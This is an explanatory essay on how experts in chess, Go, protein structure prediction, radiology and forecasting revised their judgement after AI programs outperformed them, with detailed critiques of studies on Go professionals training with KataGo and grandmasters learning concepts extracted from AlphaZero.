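# How human experts change their judgement after AI outperforms them

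## What it means for an expert to be outperformed

AI systems now match or beat skilled people at several kinds of expert work, most clearly chess and Go. Programs also predict the shapes of proteins far better than earlier methods, read some medical images more accurately than some doctors, and by some measures forecast world events as well as the best human forecasters. Most of the people who used to set the standard in these fields are still working, and they have had to decide what to do when a program's answer differs from their own. Some changed their methods, and some disputed the comparison. Others kept their own view when the program was right, or followed the program when it was wrong.

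An AI outperforms an expert when it is more accurate than the expert on a defined task under a stated measure. These qualifications matter because a program that finds pneumonia on chest X-rays may be useless for a broken wrist, and a chess program's lead over people depends on how much time both sides have.

### How AI took the lead

Chess programs overtook the best players over about a decade. In February 1996 Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, beat the IBM computer Deep Blue 4–2. Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997 by 3.5–2.5, with draws counting half a point. According to *Deep Blue*, IBM's history of the project, the machine evaluated 200 million positions per second and was the first computer to beat a reigning champion in a match under standard tournament conditions.

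Kasparov did not accept that the match had settled much. He had seen none of the machine's recent games, while IBM's team could study hundreds of his, and he suspected that human players had intervened in the second game. IBM denied it and refused another match. Kasparov had lost by only one point over six games, so the result was open to dispute, but later matches settled the question. Champions drew matches with programs in 2002 and 2003. The last known human win against a top program under normal tournament conditions came in November 2005, and a year later Deep Fritz, running on commercially available hardware, beat the champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2.

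Today a chess program has to start with a handicap to give strong players a contest. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes games in which the program gave up its queen in return for a knight, a deficit at which a strong player would normally resign. In the first 300 or so games, at roughly three minutes a side, it still scored over 86 percent against strong titled players. The organisers then allowed an extra second per move, and a single player, the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, came out ahead, by 20 to 14. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who ran the challenge, expected the program's results to get noticeably worse with each minute added to the clock, so these fast-chess figures overstate its lead at slower speeds.

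Go has far more possible positions than chess, and its professionals stayed ahead of computers until 2016. In March of that year AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the top player of the preceding decade, 4–1 in Seoul. Demis Hassabis, who heads DeepMind, recorded the match day by day in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis (2016)). In *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis (2026)), he wrote that many experts had expected the milestone to come a decade later than it did.

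A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists want to know the shape because it governs what the protein does. Laboratories can determine it by experiment, but the work is slow and may fail. Other scientists try to compute it from the sequence of amino acids. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) recounts that some successes reported in the early 1990s may have been "postdiction", meaning that the predictors already knew the structures. A group of scientists therefore set up a blind contest in 1994, the critical assessment of structure prediction (CASP). The organisers hand out sequences whose structures nobody has released yet, and the assessors compare the predictions with experimental results without knowing which team made each prediction.

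The contest's main score, GDT-TS, runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted structure over the experimental one and find the percentage of matching carbon atoms, one per amino acid, that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of each other (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). The score is the average of the four percentages:

GDT-TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

A random model scores roughly 20, a score of 50 means the overall fold is right, and a score above 95 means the model is as accurate as one built from experimental data. At CASP14, the fourteenth contest, in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold2 reached a median score of 92.4. On the hardest targets it usually scored above 80, while the next best models scored below 60.

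Some members of the assessment team, which included Lupas and colleagues, wondered at first whether the unnamed group was cheating. Lupas and colleagues could test this with X-ray data from one protein, which they had been unable to turn into a structure for almost a decade. They solved it easily with AlphaFold2's models; the other entries departed from the true shape in too many places to be much help.

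At CASP14, AlphaFold2 beat rival modelling groups that were also using software. For that same difficult protein, eleven of those groups submitted the output of a public prediction server, some with minor changes, as their best answer. The scientists who determine structures in the laboratory did not compete, and their results were used to score the predictions.

Medicine has had no comparable contest, and the evidence there is patchier. Certain programs read scans better than radiologists for certain findings, but AI in general does not. CheXNet, a 2017 program that learned from more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detects pneumonia more accurately than a panel of board-certified radiologists, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. For breast X-rays, *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) found that commercial software did so much better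 than a radiologist from a Dutch study that every modelled combination of the two did worse than the software alone. That comparison involved only one radiologist, so it may not hold for the profession, and the same analysis covers other collections of images on which the AI had no such advantage. General-purpose models do even worse on hard cases. In a 200-case test called RadLE 2.0, radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points and the best of 16 AI models scored 758, as reported in The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*.

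Researchers still dispute whether AI has caught up with the best human forecasters, who put probabilities on events such as elections or wars. The answer depends partly on which questions and which human forecasters the researchers choose.

| Field | Basis for AI's lead | What settles who was right | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Deep Blue beat Kasparov, 1997; Deep Fritz beat Kramnik, 2006 | The result of the game | Minutes to hours |
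| Go | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, 2016 | The result of the game | Hours |
| Protein structure | AlphaFold2 at CASP14, 2020 | A structure from laboratory experiment | Months in the contest, sometimes years outside it |
| Medical images | Separate studies of particular findings, with mixed results | A biopsy, the later course of the illness, or other doctors' opinion | Days to years, and for many X-ray findings never |
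| Forecasting | Disputed | Whether the event happens by the stated date | Weeks to years |

### Why the speed of feedback matters

The right-hand columns of the table matter at least as much as the dates of the contests. People correct their judgement by finding out when it was wrong. When the right answer becomes known quickly and beyond dispute, an expert can learn that a program is better and, with more work, where the difference lies. An expert who disagrees with a program can't tell which of them is right until the answer is known, which may be late or never.

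Lee got five clear results within a week in Seoul, from games that Hassabis expected to last four to five hours each. But a player can't tell from the result which of a hundred or more moves decided the game, so the results could prove that AlphaGo was stronger well before anybody could explain why. In the second game, professional commentators first took AlphaGo's thirty-seventh move for a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. During the fifth game, the commentators kept changing their minds about who was ahead until close to the end.

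Strong programs have since filled much of that gap for chess players, who can get feedback on any move from a phone in seconds. Players have good reason to trust the programs' evaluations, which are backed by thousands of finished games, but radiologists often lack that kind of evidence for a program's judgement.

Protein modellers in the CASP contest learn how accurate their predictions were at the end of each round, when the predictions are compared with experiment. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* explains that CASP runs every two years and that teams typically have three weeks to return a prediction. Outside the contest, a modeller has to wait for somebody to do the experiment, which may take years. But both sides accept the experimental result, and a single protein provides the positions of hundreds of atoms, each of which can be checked against the prediction.

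A resolved forecast supplies much less evidence. Suppose that an expert gives each of a series of unrelated events a 70 percent chance, while an AI system gives each the correct chance of 90 percent. Each event that happens favours the system by only 9 to 7, the ratio of the two probabilities, while each event that doesn't happen favours the expert by 3 to 1, even though the expert was the worse judge. On average, it takes about 26 such questions before the record favours the system by 20 to 1. At one question a month, that is more than two years, and by then the developers will probably have replaced the system. A forecaster who still doubts the AI's superiority after ten questions may therefore be reasonable.

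Outperformance is hardest to establish in radiology. A shadow on a chest X-ray may be pneumonia, fluid or a patch of collapsed lung. The patient often gets antibiotics and recovers, and nobody goes back to find out which it was. Diagnoses are easier to check in breast screening, because a biopsy can confirm a cancer, but doctors order biopsies mainly for women whose images looked suspicious. A cancer the radiologist missed may be found a year or more later, perhaps at another hospital, and the radiologist may never hear of it.

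When no definitive test exists for a finding, researchers commonly ask several radiologists and treat their shared opinion as the correct answer when scoring a program. This is a sensible workaround, but it means that a program said to outperform an expert has only agreed with the group more often than that expert did. If a radiologist thinks the group was wrong, neither the radiologist nor the program's developer has an outcome that could settle the disagreement.

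### What an expert can revise

An expert who encounters a more accurate AI may change their answer to the current case, which is a case-level update. A method-level update is a change in how the expert plays, reads, predicts or chooses in general, and it persists when no AI is available. The expert may also change their belief about standing, meaning whether the AI or people like them are more accurate.

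An expert can correct one answer after seeing an AI's result without changing their method or their opinion of the AI. Suppose a radiologist reads a chest X-ray as clear. The hospital's software marks a small spot behind a rib, and she looks again, agrees, and corrects her report. The next morning, when the software is down, she searches the first image in her usual order and gives the area behind the ribs the same quick glance as before. If a colleague asked her who was the better reader, she would name herself and put the missed spot down to a long afternoon.

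Lee Sedol's public remarks show a large change in how he saw his standing relative to AI. In *8 years later* (Lee, 2024), he wrote that he had expected "an easy victory" in his match against AlphaGo. When he retired in 2019, he told a Korean news agency that "there is an entity that cannot be defeated" (CNN, 2019), and said his one win was probably due to a bug in the program. These remarks are decent evidence of what he believed, but only his games could show whether he had started to play differently.

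Each kind of change also has different requirements. To revise a single answer, an expert needs only to see the AI's answer and give it some weight. To judge accurately how they compare with the AI, experts need a record of cases where the right answer is known. Games provide one within a week, but radiologists may not get one in their whole career. Changing method requires even more, because experts have to work out what the program does differently and then be able to do it without help. Go professionals did this in parts of their game, most visibly in the opening.

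For the same reason, a study that measures one kind of change cannot substitute for studies of the others. Experts who update their judgement on a case may also make it worse. Clinicians sometimes accept a wrong AI answer when they would have done better alone, an error known as automation bias. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), seeing an AI's predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average.

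### Losing at a task and losing a job

An expert whom AI outperforms is not necessarily replaceable. In chess, no human has had a realistic chance against the best programs for about twenty years. Yet Lichess' *2026 World Chess Championship Preview* (2026) still calls the world title chess's "most prestigious title", and on 24 November 2026 Gukesh D began defending it against Javokhir Sindarov. In the ninth game both players ran very short of time, and Sindarov lost a winning position by blundering on move 32, according to Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 9* (2026). A program would have been very unlikely to make that mistake, but a chess professional's job is to beat other people, and spectators come to watch people do it.

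At least eight years after CheXNet, demand for radiologists is at an all-time high, according to Works in Progress. This is partly because reading images is only part of their work. One commenter on the article cited its figure of 36.4 percent of working time for interpreting images, compared with 17.8 percent for talking to colleagues. Another commenter, a radiologist, found current tools good at simple, tedious jobs such as spotting lung nodules or rib fractures, but nowhere near capable of more complex diagnoses.

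AlphaFold took over the prediction of protein structures, but structural biologists continued their experiments. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that the rate at which laboratories determine structures had hardly changed since researchers gained access to AlphaFold's predictions in 2021. Lupas and colleagues had listed some of the questions AlphaFold2 left open, including how a protein reaches its shape, how it moves, and how it changes when it binds to something else.

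These three kinds of protection are not equally secure. The demand for human chess players does not depend on programs having weaknesses. A radiologist's position depends in part on what the software cannot yet do, so it could change with the next version. An expert may also leave a job they could have kept, as Lee did. By his own account, Go became even more popular in Korea after his defeat, and students there could now learn far more by studying games played by AI.

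## How Go professionals learned from AI moves

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, professionals could replay the games, but they couldn't try out their own positions on the program because DeepMind never released it. Leela, the first strong program that anybody could download, appeared in February 2017. *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) found that professionals have trained heavily with such programs ever since.

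Go is a good place to look for method-level updates because professionals still play tournament games without AI help, so anything they learn from a program has to show in their own play. Go also has complete game records going back decades and programs strong enough to grade the moves.

### How a professional studies with a program

KataGo is the program that South Korean professionals use most. A player enters a position, often from a game she has just lost, and a neural network evaluates it. KataGo's author, David Wu, explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that the network mainly predicts the most plausible next moves and each side's chance of winning. A search procedure then plays out the promising moves, which makes the program stronger than the network alone. The screen marks the program's preferred move with a blue spot and shows win probabilities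 for the alternatives.

KataGo also estimates how many points each side is ahead or behind. The American Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz, in *go lives*, that this made it more useful for study than any earlier program, because people judge a game by counting points. Win probabilities can be hard to interpret on their own because the effect of a single point varies. White gets compensation points, called komi, for moving second. *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, by a competitive player who blogs as tuesdaybornwhale, reports that on an empty board a home copy of the program gives White a 60 percent chance of winning with 7.5 points of komi and 44 percent with 6.5. One point changes White's chance by 16 percentage points there, but late in a lopsided game it may make almost no difference.

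Suppose our player defended a corner, and KataGo gives her a 47 percent chance of winning after that move, compared with 54 percent for the blue spot. She plays her own move on the screen and follows the program's reply to see how an opponent could have exploited it. She then plays the blue move and tries the most awkward answers she can think of. Finally, she might change a stone on the far side of the board and check whether the blue spot moves. If it doesn't, the sequence probably depends only on the corner, and she can memorise it. If it does, she has to work out for herself which feature of the rest of the board mattered, because the program gives only numbers.

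Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, opens KataGo every morning. Before a match, he spends most of his waking hours on it, trying to understand why it chose each move. Kim Chae-young, one of the best female players, had to abandon much of what she had learned since childhood. She says her study is more about developing a gut feeling than reasoning through each move. Both accounts come from Michelle Kim's February 2026 article in MIT Technology Review, which *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* (Griffin, 2026) reproduces almost word for word.

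### Grading 71 years of moves

In 2023 Shin, Kim and colleagues, in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used KataGo to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, KataGo chose its own best move in the same position and estimated the chance of winning after either one. This took 10,000 simulated game patterns per decision, or 58 billion in total. The decision quality index subtracts the difference from 100:

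DQI = 100 − (W_AI − W_human)

W_AI is the win probability, in percent, after the program's move, and W_human is the same probability after the player's move. In the example above, the defensive move scores 100 − (54 − 47) = 93. A move that matches the program's choice scores 100. The researchers graded only the first 60 moves of each game because earlier work by two of them found that players' learning from AI was concentrated there.

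Their second measure, the novelty index, depends on the first move at which a game departs from every earlier game in the database. If that is move number m, the index is

NI = 60 − m

A game scores 50 if someone had already played its first nine moves in the same order, but nobody had followed them with the same tenth. A higher score means the first new move came sooner.

The quality of professional play hardly changed for 66 years, which surprised the researchers, and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. The calculation allowed for differences between players, so the arrival of stronger players doesn't fully explain the rise. Novelty had been falling slowly for decades, as one would expect when each new game adds to the known sequences, but it jumped at about the same time.

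Shin and colleagues then tested whether quality had risen more for the new moves than for the rest. Their regression gives the following averages, in points on the quality index, relative to ordinary moves before AI:

| | Before AI | After AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First new move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 | 1.11 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 | 0.60 |

New moves used to be clearly worse than other moves and are now almost as good. This only weakly supports the claim in the paper's title, because by this definition each game contains one new move, about one in sixty of those graded. Although that move improved more than the others, it directly accounts for only about 3 percent of the total improvement. A good new move may also lead to better moves later, but the regression doesn't measure that. The researchers leave open whether AI increased novelty and whether novelty in turn increased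 quality.

A before-and-after comparison also can't exclude other causes. Strong programs became available to all professionals at about the same time, so there is no comparison group without access to them. Some players may have improved because Lee's defeat shocked them into working harder; Lee himself said afterwards that AlphaGo had made him realise he must study Go more. The comparison can't separate what players learned from AlphaGo's games in 2016 from what they learned by training with Leela a year later. Still, a sharp rise after 66 flat years is unlikely to be a coincidence, and some effect of AI is by far the most plausible explanation.

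The grading may also overstate the improvement, because KataGo graded the moves and many of these players had trained with KataGo or a similar program. When two moves are almost equally good, a player who has learned to choose the kind KataGo rates higher will score slightly better without playing any better. KataGo is so much stronger than people that the moves it rates highest are usually worth adopting, but the average gain was only about 0.6 points, and some of it could come from these near-ties.

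### Whether memorising explains the gain

A player could score higher by memorising KataGo's moves without understanding them. Shin and colleagues tried to test for this by dropping every move that matched the program's first choice, about 40 percent of the total. The remaining moves had also improved, which would not be expected if players had only memorised the program's first choices.

The researchers also found that the quality of moves 21 to 50 rose. By move 21, 99 percent of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before, so a player could hardly have memorised the right answer. Quality rose even in replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's line, when a memorised sequence should no longer have applied.

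The increase in novelty remained when the researchers counted only new moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It also hardly changed when they added to the database 600,000 moves from games between programs, dated just before AlphaGo's victory, so that a player who copied a program's opening would no longer get credit for inventing it.

Tuesdaybornwhale rejects these tests because a position can be new to the database but entirely routine for the players. Go players memorise joseki, standard sequences for a single corner, rather than whole boards, and early in the game the corners barely affect one another. In one of the blogger's own practice games, the full-board position became new at move 7, but every move up to move 36 was one the player had memorised for that part of the board.

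The same objection applies to the first test. In the opening, KataGo often rates more than ten moves as almost equal, and players study several of them. Dropping the program's first choice leaves the memorised second and third choices in the sample. If an opponent picks one of these alternatives, the player can still rely on preparation too.

The tests effectively rule out memorisation of whole-board sequences, which few players attempt, but memorisation of corner sequences remains a possible explanation.

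The blogger goes further and concludes that professionals have barely improved. The quality of their play rose only in the first 60 moves, while a typical game lasts about 240 moves and most of the important decisions come later.

That conclusion is too strong. If both players now come out of the opening with nearly equal chances, a one-point mistake at move 100 reduces a player's chance of winning by more than it did when one of them was already well ahead. Players could therefore have lost fewer points in later play while their score on the quality index stayed flat. Grading the later moves in points would be a fairer test.

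### Fewer mistakes, mostly early in the game

Choi, Kim and colleagues studied a shorter period, 2015 to 2019, in work published in the *Strategic Management Journal* in 2025. Their 2021 working paper covers 750,990 moves by 1,242 professionals in 25,033 games. Before Leela's release, the average professional move gave up 2.47 percentage points of win probability compared with the program's best move. Afterwards the gap shrank by 0.756 points, or about 30 percent.

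The improvement was largest early in the game. The totals come to exactly 30 moves per game, so these figures also cover only part of each game.

Much of the gain came from avoiding bad moves. The researchers counted an error whenever a player's win probability fell by at least 10 percentage points from that player's previous move. Players made 0.15 to 0.50 fewer errors per game, and their worst mistake in each game shrank by 4 to 7 percentage points. In an even position, losing a single point of territory can count as an error by this measure, so many of these mistakes would have looked minor to a spectator.

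Younger players gained more than older ones. Choi and colleagues suggest that younger players were more willing to try the programs and had less invested in the old ways of playing. This difference also makes up slightly for the lack of a control group, because a change that affected all professionals equally would not have produced it. But it isn't decisive, because young players may improve faster for other reasons.

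### A few corner patterns took over

A later study, *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025), examined the corner patterns themselves. It covered almost 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021 and recorded the first eight alternating moves in a corner. A good pattern leaves both players with about the same chance of winning. Professionals had refined the traditional patterns over centuries.

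Professionals quickly stopped playing the earlier period's favourite patterns after Leela's release. The most popular pattern of the new period was almost absent before 2017 but soon reached a share of 18.7 percent. The new patterns were also better balanced, according to the program's win probabilities.

At the same time, players came to rely on far fewer of them. The four most common patterns had accounted for between 8 and 13 percent of play in the years before Leela, and their share rose to 37 percent. The researchers also calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. It is the sum of the squared shares:

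HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The index for professionals rose from about 0.005 to 0.05. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally popular patterns that would produce the same concentration, which fell from about 200 to about 20.

The strongest players converged most. By 2021, the ten leading patterns made up 66.8 percent of play among the top tenth of professionals and 52.6 percent among the bottom tenth. Choi, Kang and colleagues think top players are better at working out why a pattern is good and how to continue from it. Mok Jin-seok, head coach of the South Korean national team, similarly thinks Shin Jin-seo absorbs AI moves better than other professionals, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo*. Another possibility is that top players have more to lose by going into a game unprepared.

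Professionals now spend less time on these opening patterns during a game and more on the later stages, where preparation runs out.

### How play became both newer and more uniform

One group of researchers' finding of more novelty is compatible with another's finding of less variety, because novelty is how much a game differs from past games, and variety is how much games from the same period differ from each other. If every professional dropped an old pattern for the same new one, play would become both newer and more uniform. This is close to what happened with the corner patterns, where four of the five leading patterns after 2017 had been rare before.

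The novelty index is harder to reconcile with convergence because it counts a sequence as new only the first time a professional plays it. Widespread copying of complete AI openings should therefore have lowered the index.

The findings probably differ because Shin and colleagues compared whole boards, whereas the study of patterns looked at corners. If each of the four corners had 200 equally popular patterns, there would be 200⁴, or 1.6 billion, possible combinations. With only 20 patterns per corner, there would still be 160,000 combinations, more than the roughly 100,000 games in the database, even before counting the different orders in which players can arrive at them. Real players don't choose each corner independently, but the arithmetic shows how the corners can become far more alike while most full-board openings remain new.

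Morse's account of what professionals learned gives another reason. KataGo often breaks off a standard pattern halfway through and plays elsewhere when the rest of the board makes that worthwhile. Players who adopt this habit combine the same few patterns in many different orders. The habit is also a general lesson about the game that players can't apply by memorising corner patterns.

Some of the jump in novelty may have been temporary. As the database fills with games from the AI period, players should find it harder to depart from recorded games early on, and the index should fall again. The data end in 2021, which is too early to show whether this happened.

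### Imitation and understanding

Journalists often use match rates to show how closely professionals follow AI. Michelle Kim's article cites a 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League (baduk is Korean for Go), in which Shin Jin-seo's moves matched AI's 37.5 percent of the time, compared with an average of 28.5 percent. But a match doesn't prove imitation. In the 71-year database, about 40 percent of opening moves matched KataGo's choice, and players made most of those moves before any strong program existed. Many positions have an obvious best move, and the strongest human player would match a stronger program more often than weaker players do even if he had never studied with one.

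Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, told Michelle Kim that top players can copy AI's moves but haven't yet worked out the general principles behind them. Researchers have tried to extract such principles from a chess program and teach them to grandmasters. In his book, which Go Magic's *Learning from Pro autobiographies #4* quotes, Shin Jin-seo treats the blue spot, which marks the program's recommended move, as merely the correct move and says that real study means looking for something better.

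Shin Jin-seo tested his preparation in July 2026, in three games against KataGo. He started each game with two extra stones, worth about 18.5 points. He had five hours to think, while the program had to move within 20 seconds, according to the Chinese news report *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (观察者网, 2026). Many in the Go world would have counted a single win as a success. Shin lost the first game and won the other two.

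In the second game Shin Jinseo chose one of the largest and most complicated corner patterns, which filled much of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. Morse says Shin had memorised the right answers from KataGo itself. Those answers helped him through the opening, but the pressure grew in the middle game until he thought he was losing, as he later said in a report by the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He steadied himself, found the right move and won by 4.5 points.

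Morse thinks Shin Jin-seo calculated sequences of moves better than KataGo in this match, but KataGo was better at judging the resulting positions. A player may see that two sequences would both leave him ahead by seven to nine points but have no reliable way to tell which is better. If Morse is right, professionals have found this whole-board judgement the hardest thing to learn from AI, which would explain why their measured gains are concentrated in the opening.

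The match is only weak evidence that the best humans are catching up. FineArt, another strong program, wins about 90 percent of its casual games against professionals who get the same two-stone handicap. With a 10 percent chance in each game, a player would win at least two out of three only about 3 percent of the time, so either Shin Jin-seo was exceptionally well prepared or the conditions helped him. The conditions probably did help, because the organisers had switched off KataGo's special mode for handicap games and the program couldn't compute during his turns. Lee has had a similar experience since he retired. He recalled in Kim's *Can't stop AI in Go* that he lost to an AI despite a two-stone start, and barely won when it had 20 seconds a move and he had unlimited time.

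Shin Jin-seo said he hadn't beaten AI but was now sure he had narrowed the gap, according to the headline of 김 (2026), *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신*.

### Who gained access, and what Lee thinks was lost

For decades, ambitious players trained under leading male professionals, and Nam says women had little access to their circles. Now women can study with the same AI programs as everyone else. In 2022 Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament, where she lost to Shin Jin-seo. Two years later Kim Chae-young won the postseason playoffs of the Korean league as the only woman competing. These successes fit Nam's explanation, but two careers aren't enough to establish how much AI contributed.

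Kim Chae-young also describes a change in how she saw herself relative to other players. The top men had seemed invincible to her, but when she reviewed their games with AI, she found that they made mistakes too.

Go has lost some of its appeal because openings have become more uniform. Ke Jie, the Chinese champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, complained in 2021 that watching the same opening moves over and over was tiring and painful. Park Jeong-sang, a South Korean commentator, says that moves once considered common sense have disappeared. But fans still prefer human games to games between programs, which Park considers too complex to follow and too flawless to be exciting.

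Lee Sedol's objection is more fundamental. He told Michelle Kim that he had learned Go as an art, and that copying moves "from an answer key" isn't art. He used to inspire fans by developing new techniques, and he felt that this reason for playing was gone. By the end of his 25-year career, he could no longer enjoy the game, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol*.

The figures on corner patterns support part of his complaint. An original opening also gives its inventor less of an advantage than it used to, because the next opponent can use KataGo to look for the best reply the same evening. But the figures don't cover the middle game, where positions soon become too complicated to prepare for and players still have to find their own moves. Whether the openings of the AI period are less beautiful than the ones they replaced is a matter of taste.

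Lee now designs board games and teaches at a university in Ulsan. *Marking 10th anniv. of legendary AI-human Go match* (Nam, 2026) reports that in April 2026 he accepted a plaque from Hassabis marking ten years since his match against AlphaGo. He has recently become more hopeful about Go. He says every player dreams of a masterpiece, a game without mistakes between two evenly matched opponents, and he thinks AI might help people play one.

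## How chess grandmasters were taught concepts found inside an AI

Chess programs, which players call engines, show a preferred move and a score, as KataGo does, but the player has to work out the reason for the move.

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, so it is a good place to look for ideas that people have missed. Players have found patterns by studying its games, but people searching by hand tend to find things they already partly know. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead searched the program's internal numbers, then tried to teach what they found to four of the best players in the world.

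### Finding a concept among the numbers

Like KataGo, AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The network processes a position in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. One late layer produces 16,384 of them.

Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, z. A direction is a list of weights, v, with one weight per activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a total, v·z, that should be high when the concept is present. This strong assumption has worked in many other networks, but a search that relies on it will miss any concept the network stores in another way.

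Nobody could label examples of a concept that nobody had yet identified, so the researchers took their examples from AlphaZero's search. From a given position, the search settles on one continuation and rejects others as worse. If there is a reason for the choice, some direction should give higher totals along the chosen line (z⁺) than along a rejected one (z⁻). The researchers looked for the simplest such direction:

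minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + …

subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every depth t

A list of zeros would satisfy this trivially, so it has to be excluded. Keeping the sum of the weights small forces most of them to zero, which removes activations unrelated to the concept.

Suppose a layer had only three activations. Two moves into the chosen line they are 4, 1 and 6, and two moves into a rejected line they are 4, 3 and 2. The weights (0, 0, 1) give the chosen line a total of 6 and the rejected line a total of 2, so this direction passes at that depth because the chosen line's total is higher. The real calculation repeats the comparison at every depth and includes rejected lines that branch off a move or two later. These extra comparisons make it harder for a meaningless direction to pass. For plans meant to prevent something, the rejected line's total must be higher instead.

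To find advanced ideas, the researchers started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, the standard chess rating, so the stronger one would score about 61 percent against the other. The stronger version's advantage came from what AlphaZero learned late in its training.

The researchers also had to choose which layers of AlphaZero's network to search. They fed it positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, then counted how many independent directions each set filled. The raw positions were almost equally varied, with 728 directions for AlphaZero and 730 for the grandmasters. In the late layer with 16,384 activations, AlphaZero's games filled 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. The difference is only about 5 percent, and a direction isn't necessarily a concept, but it suggested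 that this layer was a place to look.

### Discarding what nobody could learn or what people already knew

Most directions found this way are useless. Some fit a single position and nothing else, while others are ordinary chess knowledge.

Schut and colleagues removed the first kind by testing whether another network could learn each concept. They collected positions in which the same direction separated AlphaZero's chosen line from a worse one. The student was an early training snapshot of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on fewer than a fifth of these positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Students trained on a concept's own positions improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so the gain didn't come only from learning from a stronger player. This stage eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates.

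The second filter compared each remaining direction with human play. The researchers tried to rebuild it from the main directions in the grandmasters' games, then from those in AlphaZero's games, and measured the error each time:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

A concept passed the second filter only if the result was positive for every number of building blocks allowed. This removed 27.1 percent of the concepts that had survived the first filter. Out of every 1,000 concepts, about 24 survived the first filter and 17 or 18 survived both.

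The novelty calculation compares games as AlphaZero's network represents them. It can't detect ideas that a grandmaster understands but seldom gets to play, so the grandmasters had to judge whether an idea was new to people.

### Four champions and about a hundred puzzles

The four grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Gukesh D, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to Lichess' *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blogger's review of the work. All four hold or have held a world title. The published scores are anonymous.

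Each grandmaster received three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each. In the first phase, they chose a move in every position and wrote down their thoughts. In the second, they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's move and the main continuations. In the third, they solved new positions for the same concepts without help. Nobody told them which positions belonged together or what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

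| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 positions (25 percent) at first and 24 of 51 (47 percent) at the end. Because the final positions were new and the engine was off, this tests whether their method changed, and such tests are unusual at this level of skill. Nearly half of the gain came from the grandmaster who started at zero, and the fourth grandmaster's score barely changed.

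Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. On average, they rose by 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 for that average, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. But the changes are whole numbers, and with eight rises, three ties and two falls, the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.3. If rises and falls were equally likely, eight or more of the ten scores that changed would rise about one time in 18. So the improvement is probably real, but the evidence is much weaker than the published standard error suggests.

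It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. The researchers split the puzzles at random between the first and last phases, which protects against one set being systematically easier. But this doesn't rule out that players learned a more general lesson, to take strange moves seriously, after seeing a dozen solutions that looked wrong at first sight. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that top players look for non-obvious ideas anyway. That is true, but players in a tournament don't get the hint that every position has a surprising answer.

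A second group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions and then taken the same final test, to show whether learning the concepts caused the improvement. The study made this comparison for the student networks but not for the grandmasters. It included only four grandmasters, each taught a different set of concepts, so it shows only that some of the world's best players can move closer to AlphaZero's choices after seeing a few examples. Nobody tested whether the effect lasted or helped them win games.

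### A bishop that goes to the wrong square first

In one puzzle, White has a bishop to bring into play early in the game. The grandmaster put it on e3, a natural square where it helps control the centre. AlphaZero put it on g5, where Black can chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had chosen. The only difference is that Black has had a free pawn move, which normally helps Black.

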